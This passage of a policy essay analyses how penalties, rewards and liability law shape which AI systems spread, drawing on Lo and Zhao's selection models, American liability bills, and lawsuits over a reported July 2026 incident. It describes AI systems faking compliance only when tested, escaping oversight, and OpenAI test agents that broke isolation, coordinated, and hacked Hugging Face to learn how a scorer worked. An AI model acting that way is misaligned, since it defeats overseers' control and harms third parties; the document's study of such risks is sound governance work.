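*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about audits that check whether companies remove people's data from trained models. In its simulations, excessive fines imposed costs on society without a proportional gain in compliance.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Instead of taking copies away from badly behaved systems, people can help well-behaved ones to get more. Lo and Zhao have in mind extra data, hardware or capital. Let the reward be worth a fraction *B* of a system's normal growth, and suppose that a compliant system receives it with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Their relative growth factors are then 1 − *c* + *sB* and 1 + (1 − *s*)*B*, and compliance wins when

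(2*s* − 1)*B* > *c*.

If compliance reduces a system's normal growth by 10% and people pick the right system 90% of the time, the reward has to exceed 12.5% of normal growth. At 75% accuracy it has to exceed 20%, and if people choose at random, no reward is large enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, with accuracy in place of relatedness. Under that rule, helping a relative spreads if the benefit times relatedness exceeds the cost.

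Rewards look safer than penalties in their model partly because it assumes that display systems can fool the test for deployment but not the observations on which people base rewards. This assumption seems generous. If display systems could fool both equally well, they would always collect the reward, while a compliant system would miss it whenever the evaluator erred. Compliance would then win only while *B* stayed below (*d* − *c*)/*e*, which is 0.5 with the numbers in the original example, so too large a reward would favor display systems just as a penalty does.

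Rewards, however, have an advantage over penalties in preventing escape. A system that runs beyond the evaluator's reach forgoes the reward, so a larger reward makes leaving less attractive. This holds even when escape is less burdensome than compliance, in which case no penalty can work. A government that cannot stop developers from moving abroad might still keep them by offering approved systems cheap chip time or public contracts.

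Help after a breakdown can also reward good behaviour. If people restore well-behaved systems first when a shared fault hits a whole lineage, good behaviour works as insurance, and selection can favour it even though it is a disadvantage in normal times. But the share of good behaviour that selection favours cannot exceed the chance of a shared failure in each generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. If such failures strike in 2% of generations and the disadvantage is 10%, the maximum share is 20%. The maximum drops to zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

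Lo and Zhao also sampled 400,000 combinations of assumed values. When help came only after failures, selection favoured enough good behaviour to sustain the human population in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal growth raised this to 36.4%. They chose the ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a forecast, but the gap suggests that steady rewards are much more effective than emergency help.

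### Who does the checking

To reward good behaviour in AI systems, someone has to find out which systems behave well. A company that tests AI products carefully before buying pays for all the tests, but everyone benefits if AI systems behave better as a result. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people: careful ones, who spend resources to find out which systems deserve help, and indiscriminate ones, who help at random. If both kinds benefit equally from better AI, the careful ones do worse and gradually disappear. Selection then also stops favouring good behaviour in AI systems.

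The outcome is better if careful people keep part of the benefit, as a firm does when its tests spare it a costly failure. Even then, checking sustains itself only if enough buyers are careful, because a few cannot change what AI developers find profitable. If careful buyers are right 95% of the time and the rest are right half the time, Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that a reward of 20% covers a compliance cost of 10% only when at least 56% of buyers are careful.

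In the model, these habits spread through human reproduction, which is too slow to matter for policy. Firms can drop a costly habit in one budget round, so the same problem could appear much sooner in a market. The natural remedy is to pay for the checking collectively, through taxes or licence fees, so that nobody saves money by skipping it. Lo and Zhao call for institutions that can evaluate AI behaviour and direct resources accordingly, but do not work out how to fund them.

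The strength of a penalty also depends on whether people can work without AI, because a threat to withdraw a system is not credible if nobody can manage without it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao make the strongest possible penalty proportional to the share of people who keep up that ability. With their illustrative numbers, the share must exceed 40% for compliance to be the better strategy, and selection keeps it that high only if the chance of a serious AI failure is above 12% per human generation. As AI becomes more reliable, selection preserves less of this ability, so the penalty that people can credibly impose becomes weaker.

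### After the restriction ends

Suppose a regulator sets the penalty well, compliant systems take over, and the restriction then lapses. Compliance still puts a system at a disadvantage, *c*, and nothing now offsets it. If people help all systems alike, the size of a compliant lineage relative to a self-directed one is multiplied by roughly 1 − *c* in each generation. In Lo and Zhao's example, *c* is 5% and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation. Over one human generation, the compliant lineage's relative size falls to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of what it was. If the two lineages started at equal size, the self-directed one would end with 93% of the instances and the compliant one with 7%.

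This can happen only if some self-directed systems survive the restriction. If none do, the least compliant type that remains takes over, until someone introduces an even less compliant one.

The decline may take a long time to show. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people still favoured well-behaved systems after failures but had ended both penalties and other rewards. With 50 AI generations to a human generation, the share of good behaviour still averaged at least 87% over the first human generation. In the long run it fell to 48%, 38% and 20%, but it typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to those levels. A review held five years after a rule's repeal could easily find nothing wrong. If display systems had won under the restriction, however, their bad behaviour would appear as soon as the tests stopped mattering, without any system having changed.

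Lo and Zhao conclude that rewards for good behaviour should be in place before controls end. If the rewards come later, well-behaved systems have to recover from a small share, and recovery takes longer after a longer gap. Having agents police each other may only delay misalignment. In the simulated populations of *Interactive Alignment* (2026), it kept agents aligned for longer, but their alignment eventually collapsed.

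Retraining can undo good conduct without any selection between lineages. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an idealised learner trained first where people always reward good conduct, then in an automated environment that rewards only finishing the task. After 100 encounters with people, it takes 100 automated encounters before half of the learner's instances misbehave. But an inspector who checks one instance at each automated encounter will more likely than not see a violation within the first 12. If the learner has had 1,000 encounters with people instead, that number rises only to about 37.

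Those figures assume that the learner weighs all its experience equally. If each new experience counts for a tenth of its disposition, seven encounters are enough to reverse it, however long the good training lasted. The paper's experiments with small neural networks also suggest that retaining past experience matters, though the paper does not claim that deployed language models work the same way. The sensible precaution for a regulator is to make approval lapse when a developer retrains a model, even if the retraining is unrelated to safety.

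A developer can instead build in a prohibition that no later training can remove, which prevents erosion but also prevents correction. Brennan and colleagues consider an action that the designer has forbidden but that people want 5% of the time. If only the instances that do what people want are copied, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average. Fixed prohibitions therefore suit clearly unacceptable conduct much better than matters on which opinion may change.

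### What the assumptions hide

The penalty model assumes fixed types that pass unchanged from parent to copy. In practice, developers can retrain a self-directed system into a compliant one within weeks, which would make a good penalty work much faster than selection alone. They can also search for easier ways to pass a test. Faking compliance is then likely to get easier over time, lowering the upper limit on the penalty, so a penalty that worked in the first year may help fakes spread in the third. A system can also mix types by complying only when it recognises a test.

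Lo and Zhao examine this kind of search in their work on how fast AI systems adapt. When the test rewards slightly the wrong behaviour, an agent's score keeps improving while its true performance settles below the best attainable. Competition on real results can eventually correct the population, but it does so most slowly when the test is nearly right, so small flaws in an evaluation may last longest.

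The model also assumes *no shocks*, meaning no event that hits a whole lineage at once. This leaves out the insurance value of good behaviour, which would favour compliance, but it also leaves out a risk from how regulators work. The formulas spread the evaluator's mistakes evenly, so a compliant lineage loses a small, steady fraction of its instances. A licensing authority usually judges an AI model as a whole, and its verdict applies to every instance. Because growth compounds, occasional large losses do more damage than steady small ones. If each mistake hits the whole lineage and the other assumptions stay the same, the upper limit in the original example falls from 0.556 to about 0.435. At a penalty of 1, the first mistake eliminates a compliant lineage.

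Brennan and colleagues show how easily a strict rule can remove a careful system. They consider a learner whose built-in reluctance to take a forbidden action is equivalent to 10,000 earlier lessons against it. One monitored instance would take the action an average of 0.014 times in 139 encounters. But if a regulator withdraws the whole deployment after one violation by any of 100 instances, the deployment has only a 25% chance of surviving 139 encounters per instance.

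Finally, Lo and Zhao chose the *costs for illustration* and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions. Nobody has measured what fraction of its growth a real AI system loses to compliance, display or escape, so the range from 0.123 to 0.556 should not appear in any regulation. The direction of each effect does carry over, and so does the warning that the range can be empty.

### Four quantities to ask about

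Anyone who designs or judges a rule on copying can ask for rough estimates of the same four quantities.

The **cost of compliance** is what a system loses by obeying a restriction. A developer can measure it by running the same product with and without the required safeguards and comparing sales, speed and chip time. Since developers have a reason to exaggerate the loss, the regulator should repeat some of the comparisons.

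The **error rate** needs two figures, one for good systems that fail and one for bad systems that pass. An evaluator can measure both by mixing models with known behaviour in with the real candidates, and by testing some models twice on fresh samples. The error rate is the easiest of the four to measure, and an authority that cannot state its own has no basis for choosing a severe penalty.

A regulator can estimate the cost of faking by paying an independent team to build a model that passes the test without behaving well, and recording what the team spends. If faking costs less than honest compliance, the regulator needs to replace the test before anyone debates penalties. It also needs to repeat the exercise, because faking gets cheaper as methods spread.

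The **cost of escape** is the extra expense of running the same system where the rule does not apply, such as in another country, on private hardware or through a server company that does not check what its customers run. This cost varies greatly between systems. A small model with published weights can be moved almost for free, so a penalty that restrains a large hosted model may only push the small one to places where regulators cannot see it.

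## Choosing a liability rule for harm done by autonomous agents

A replication penalty works only if somebody imposes it. Under a liability rule, victims sue and courts award damages, which imposes the penalty without an official deciding how many copies may run.

Suppose two lineages of bookkeeping agents start out equally common. Each instance earns $600 a month and costs $500 to run. An instance of lineage A causes an outsider a $10,000 loss once in 100 months on average, and an instance of lineage B once in 1,000 months. If owners don't have to pay for these losses, each instance makes a profit of $100 a month, and owners who spend all their profit on more instances get a monthly growth factor of 1.20. If owners must pay in full, expected damages of $100 a month per instance stop A's growth, while B, with expected damages of $10, still grows by 18% a month. After a year there are seven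 times as many instances of B as of A. The damages act as a replication penalty of about 0.17 on A and 0.02 on B.

Courts look at actual harm, so merely learning to pass a safety test doesn't help an agent when a victim sues. An agent can still benefit if its victims don't notice their losses or can't trace them. If victims recover only half of what they lose, B's lead after a year shrinks from sevenfold to about 2.6-fold.

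Insurers can have the same effect before any court has ruled. They may charge more to cover agents with bad records or refuse to cover them, and cautious customers then buy something else. But a company pays the damages, and a rich company can keep a loss-making agent running to gain market share.

### What the victim has to prove

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute is whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Two other options are product liability and a rule like the one that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs.

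| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who pays | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused the harm | Whoever was careless | Precautions a court will recognise |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | Usually the developer | Safer designs and clear warnings |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm | Whoever the law names | Any precaution that pays for itself, and fewer risky agents |
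| Employer-style rule | The agent, while doing its job, did something that would be a wrong if a person did it | The deployer | Careful choice and supervision of agents |

Under *negligence*, a developer is liable, roughly, for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. If a $20,000 confirmation step would have averted $50,000 of expected losses, a developer who left it out was negligent. A developer who has taken all such precautions pays nothing for the harm that remains. So if lineage A already meets the standard, it keeps growing by 20% a month, although each instance still does $100 of harm.

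The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence affects how carefully people do something, but not how much of it they do. For AI agents, the amount of activity is the number of instances, so this is probably the most important difference between the two rules for anyone who wants to influence copying.

The choice of liability rule matters more if care cannot remove the risk. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate for agents for this reason. Haykel (2025) gives a small example in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against such purchases.

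*Product liability* depends on whether a product was defective. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. A claimant who alleges bad design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without that design. A claimant who alleges a missing warning would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a system's design, which makes it harder for a developer to deny responsibility for them.

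The alternative-design test helps select for safer agents. Once a rival sells a safer agent at a similar price, victims can cite it as evidence against the riskier one, so the spread of a safe lineage makes the others more expensive to sell. But if nobody knows how to build a safer version, the victim may lose. The bill allows for this by separately making the developer of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product pay even if it took "all possible care", though the victim must still prove the defect.

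*Strict liability* removes arguments about care and design. Developers gain from every accident they avoid, so they have a reason to look for precautions that courts don't know about. But they pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit. If customers valued lineage A at $700 a month and paid $600, each instance would be worth running even after its $100 of harm, yet its owner would make no profit.

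Under an *employer-style rule*, only the agent's conduct matters, so the victim does not have to examine the model's training. But courts do not normally ask whether something without legal status broke the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains. The institute proposes giving agents legal duties but no rights. A legislature could instead tell courts to judge the act as if a human employee had done it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil on the gap that either change would close: agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

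Any of these rules could make either the developer or the deployer pay. In a well-informed market the choice would matter less than it seems, because deployers who had to pay for harm would offer less for risky models, and developers would lose sales. In practice few deployers can judge a model's risks in advance, which favours making the developer pay for faults that all copies share. The deployer, though, knows more about the task, the permissions it gave the agent and how the agent was supervised.

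### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when a society should rely on lawsuits after harm and when it should set rules beforehand. The answer depends on whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a suit, and how much each system costs to run.

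Liability works better than regulation when the people who run an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, since they can then choose the right precautions themselves. This is usually true of ordinary mistakes by agents. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds, for example, knows its customers, its margins and its worst likely loss. It is much less clear that developers understand rare disasters better than a regulator, since they may never have seen one either. A regulator that collected incident reports from every developer might know more than any one of them.

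**Ability to pay.** A person or company that is *judgment-proof* cannot pay all the damages a court would award, so the damages beyond its means do not deter it. OpenAI can refund a box of eggs, but no company could pay for the harm done by a pandemic.

**Operators may escape suit.** Victims may not know that an agent harmed them, may be unable to find its operator, or may have lost too little to hire a lawyer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported its own agents' part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An anonymous person running the same agents on rented servers would have had a strong reason not to report it. If an agent pays for its own servers, victims may have no one to sue.

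**Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. This favours liability for harms that are rare and large enough to justify a trial. Agents may also cause many small losses, for which trials are too expensive. Class actions can help, and so can a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault, which Haykel calls the "net". The fund deters nobody if every company contributes the same amount, so contributions should increase with the number of instances a company runs and with those instances' accident record.

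By these tests, liability suits moderate harms when victims can find the agent's owner. It works badly when the harm would exceed the owner's wealth or nobody could trace the owner, and the case for rules that apply before harm occurs is then much stronger. Shavell argued that using both is often best, because each leaves gaps.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil tries to extend liability to disasters that nobody could pay for. Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that training and deploying advanced AI is abnormally dangerous. Courts already apply strict liability to blasting with explosives for this reason. Under negligence, a victim would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, which is hard if nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.

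Strict liability is not enough by itself, because a developer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose deploying a powerful agent carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A developer with $20 billion would lose all of it if the disaster happened, so its expected loss is only $20 million. It would therefore treat the risk as a five-hundredth of its true size.

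Weil proposes charging for the danger earlier, when a failure of the same kind as the feared disaster does harm small enough to compensate. For example, an agent might break out of its permitted environment and damage one company. A court would then add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond the victim's loss, to cover the disaster that might have happened. If such failures occur in 10% of deployments, punitive damages must be $100 billion per case to average the required $10 billion per deployment.

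Few companies could pay that. The next table ignores ordinary compensation and assumes that a company pays until its money runs out.

| Developer's assets | Most it can pay per failure | Expected payment per deployment | Share of the $10 billion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $20 million | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion or more | $100 billion | $10 billion | 100% |

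Even so, the proposal raises the expected payment of the company with $20 billion a hundredfold, from $20 million to $2 billion. But the company with $200 million can run the same agent at an expected cost nearly $10 billion lower than its richest rival. In Lo and Zhao's terms, companies with few assets can escape liability at little cost. Imposing large liability without checking that companies can pay therefore moves risky agents towards companies with little to lose, including subsidiaries that larger companies set up to run them.

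Developers can also reduce expected damages without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose a developer trains away most of the small failures, so that they occur in 1% of deployments instead of 10%, while the chance of disaster stays at 1 in 1,000. If the award remains $100 billion, expected damages fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil proposes tying the award to how far the precautions that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one. That is the right principle, but a court would have to judge how far they overlap, which AI researchers dispute.

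The 1 in 1,000 chance is also a guess. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $10 billion, and accident records couldn't show which figure is correct. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court wrote that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. An award of $100 billion for a failure that did $50 million of damage would be 2,000 times the compensation. Weil's plan would almost certainly need legislation, which courts might still strike down.

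The method looks more practical for mid-sized disasters. If the feared harm is $10 billion instead of $10 trillion, and the other numbers stay the same, damages for each compensable failure have to be $100 million. Many developers could pay that, and courts could correct their estimates as cases accumulated.

### Insurance, caps and safe harbours

*Mandatory insurance* is the obvious answer to judgment-proof companies. If the law required $20 billion of cover in the example, an insurer would have to charge at least $2 billion per deployment, because it would expect to pay out in 10% of cases. The company with $200 million could no longer deploy the agent unless it reduced the failure rate enough to make the premium affordable. Insurers could also charge for each running instance, which would directly discourage companies from running more copies.

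However, an insurer that covers the first $20 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion. AI instances that share weights may also all fail together, whereas car insurers can rely on most drivers not crashing on the same day. Several states, including New York and California, bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, so a legislature that adopted Weil's plan would have to change that rule too.

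A *cap* limits what a company can owe, which makes insurance easier to sell. The United States did this for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with a pool that reactor operators pay into after a large accident. But a cap favours agents that fail rarely and disastrously over agents that do the same average harm in smaller, more frequent accidents. Suppose one agent does $1 billion of harm in 1 of 100 deployments and another does $100 billion of harm in 1 of 10,000. Both do an average of $10 million of harm per deployment. Under a $1 billion cap, the first agent's developer still expects to pay $10 million per deployment, but the second's expects to pay only $100,000.

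A *safe harbour* protects a company from suits if it meets certain conditions. Haykel calls this the "carrot" and gives outside audits and disclosure as example conditions. The RISE Act of 2025, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect developers when professionals use their products in work for clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish known limitations and failure modes and keep the information up to date. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

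Safe harbours may encourage developers to disclose information they would otherwise hide for fear of lawsuits. But they also make liability depend on paperwork or tests rather than actual harm, and a system can meet those requirements and still behave badly. Liability also gives a developer with complete immunity no reason to take further precautions. The AI LEAD Act takes a better approach, in which violating a safety regulation makes a product defective with respect to the risk in question, while compliance counts in the developer's favour but does not rule out liability. Lawmakers could also exempt audited developers from punitive damages only, so that they still compensate their victims.

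### Four American proposals

Politicians who disagree about AI regulation call for "liability", but the main proposals differ a good deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley wants new statutes, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

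| Proposal | Who would pay | When | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | After careless design, poor warnings, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Nearly all AI systems |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers | Whenever their model causes catastrophic harm | The largest general-purpose models |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | When their agents cause harm, even if they took reasonable care | AI agents |
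| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | After hacking, depending on what they knew and did | Hacking by agents |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill lets the victim collect from the deployer, who may then try to recover the money from the developer. This gives businesses a reason to avoid building on a model from a company that might not survive. Otherwise, a deployer is liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill also voids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

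The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary. That would help earlier victims, but it cannot change decisions developers have already made.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill for legislatures. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. All frontier developers in the chain would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. Because the bill adds up harm over any 12 months, a million instances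 of a model that each did $1,000 of property damage in a year would appear to reach the threshold. This would give developers a reason to limit the number of instances even if no single accident was serious.

For the very worst disasters, the bill doesn't solve the problem Weil was trying to solve, because it imposes strict liability only after a catastrophe, when the developer may be unable to pay. It should work quite well at deterring a rich company from risking a $2 billion accident. But in the $10 trillion example, the developer with $20 billion still faces an expected cost of only $20 million. Punitive damages for smaller failures, or compulsory insurance, would strengthen the bill.

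The Future of Life Institute's companion bill for lesser harms, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would make frontier models products under state law. When deciding whether a model is defective, courts would have to consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release. Deployers and distributors could also owe damages in proportion to their contribution to the harm. Neither bill allows the defence that a model "acted on its own".

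Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that reasonable care would be no defence. The draft is therefore closer to pure strict liability than the AI LEAD Act is, and unlike the institute's strict-liability bill, it would apply even without a catastrophe. Of the four, it would probably do most to reduce the number of risky agents that meet every accepted standard of care, such as lineage A.

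Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the same month. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

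The threat of prison partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because executives fear prison even when their company has no money to pay damages. The conditions about knowledge are more of a problem, because operators who are liable only for what they know have a reason not to look closely at what their agents do. A "should have known" standard is better, because a developer cannot escape liability by choosing not to test.

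### Small firms, open weights and slow courts

Liability may hurt small companies even when their products do little harm. When a product does less harm, damages fall much more than the cost of defending a lawsuit, and large companies can spread that cost over more customers. The AI LEAD Act sets no minimum size for the developers it covers. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, even for personal use, so it could apply to a hobbyist who retrains a downloaded model.

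The institute's bills avoid this by covering only frontier models, but a fixed threshold encourages developers to stay just below it. Distillation makes that easier, because a distilled model may need far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If small models become capable of serious harm, the exemption will help them spread. An exemption based on what a model can do would be harder to administer but harder to exploit. Legislators could also keep small companies liable and reduce their legal costs, for instance with a cheap tribunal for minor claims.

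Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. Unlike a company that hosts its model, they cannot limit what they owe by withdrawing the model after the first accident. On the day of release, they would have to weigh the harm from all future copies, usually without earning anything from them. If the expected harm were just one cent for each of the two billion downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, the total would be about $20 million, which a large company could pay but a university group could not.

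The institute's strict-liability bill exempts universities and makes other frontier developers liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. The AI LEAD Act protects a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a modification counts as substantial only if the developer did not reasonably anticipate it. Since developers know that users strip safety training out of open models, this protection may be weaker than it looks.

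Supporters of open release say it helps defenders and makes AI more transparent, and 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban it. If they are right, open developers create benefits they aren't paid for, and full liability would discourage too many releases. If open models instead make attacks much easier, exempting their developers from liability would shift copying towards models that nobody can recall. A reasonable compromise would hold developers liable only for the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already download, though this added danger would be difficult to prove in court.

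Lastly, *courts are slow*. The Institute for Law & AI told Senate leaders that judges, who can decide only the cases before them, may react late and may penalise the wrong actors. By Lo and Zhao's estimate of how long a generation of AI systems lasts, a three-year lawsuit spans three to twelve generations, so the developer may have retired the agent by the time damages are paid.

Delay matters less if companies know the rule in advance, because they can set money aside from the first day, but it still weakens deterrence. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats $100 million due in five years as $62 million today, and a start-up that discounts by 30% treats it as $27 million. Charging interest from the date of the harm partly corrects this. An injunction, which the AI LEAD Act would allow, also helps, because a judge can order a company to stop running an agent long before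 anyone has settled how much the company owes.

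## Working out who pays under present law

While Congress debates liability bills, courts must apply existing law to harm done by agents. The best-known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake.

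Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco Superior Court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes. The California Attorney General sued for the state in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The broadest is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined.

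| Plaintiff | Defendants | Legal basis | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST (September) | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on the state hacking law | An order against further unauthorised access, and legal fees |
| California (November) | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changed practices, civil penalties and surrender of profits |
| Four advocacy groups (November) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | Unfair competition | A court order restraining the companies |

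None of these suits would compensate Hugging Face, which had not sued when LASST filed. Unless OpenAI has paid it privately, Hugging Face has so far borne its own losses.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation. According to Stanciuc, legal experts doubt that prosecutors could prove intent when an agent acted on its own.

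METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. If employees had done this, prosecutors might have charged the company, because American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But an agent is not an employee, and no established rule attributes a program's reasoning to its owner.

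Prosecutors could look instead at what managers knew. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that wilful blindness can stand in for knowledge if a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. Deliberately ignoring such signs might amount to wilful blindness, but missing them would be at most carelessness, which is not enough for this crime.

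LASST relies on California's hacking law, which also covers someone who knowingly and without permission *causes* access to a computer. That wording fits a company that runs agents better than the federal law's wording does. A court would still have to decide whether it is enough that OpenAI knew it was running agents able to attack computers, or whether it must have known that those agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

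Only the owner or lessee of a computer can bring a civil suit under the state hacking law. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business's violation of another law, but only if the plaintiff has lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing people about the incident. Its argument is a serious one because the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

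### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, OpenAI could have argued that the agents' unforeseen decisions broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the break-in.

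The statute does not create a new right to sue. A plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. If Hugging Face had been careless with its own security, for example, OpenAI could ask a court to reduce any damages.

AB 316 may also help LASST less than it would help Hugging Face. The statute concerns harm to the plaintiff, and LASST's harm is the hours it chose to spend responding to an attack on another organisation. OpenAI can argue that this harm is too remote without invoking the AI's autonomy. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

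### The care that OpenAI owed

Hugging Face could win a negligence claim without proving intent, but it would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a kind of damage that negligence law compensates.

If the allegations are true, the evidence of carelessness looks fairly strong. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. It says agents then quickly built a new message board. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face reported it days later.

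Both plaintiffs also object that OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on released models. This objection is weaker, because testing the worst a model can do may require removing the safeguards. But the more dangerous the test, the more care OpenAI owed in containing and monitoring it.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose that monitoring that could stop 80 such incidents would have cost $5 million. Under the usual comparison of a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent, omitting the monitoring would have been negligent if the expected harm averaged more than $62,500 per incident. A court would need to know how serious the incidents were, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them.

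OpenAI has replied that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The reply could even hurt OpenAI, because if every lab knew of the danger, it was foreseeable.

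The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face than proving carelessness, because California courts generally refuse damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Much of what a hacked company spends on investigators and repairs may also count as purely financial loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for such costs, but only if they prove a violation, which brings back the problem of intent.

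### Whether an unreleased model is a product

Strict product liability would avoid the argument about whether the company took enough care, and American courts extend it to bystanders as well as buyers. But it normally applies only to products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". If that is right, a strict product liability claim would probably fail, even if a court accepted that AI models in general can be products.

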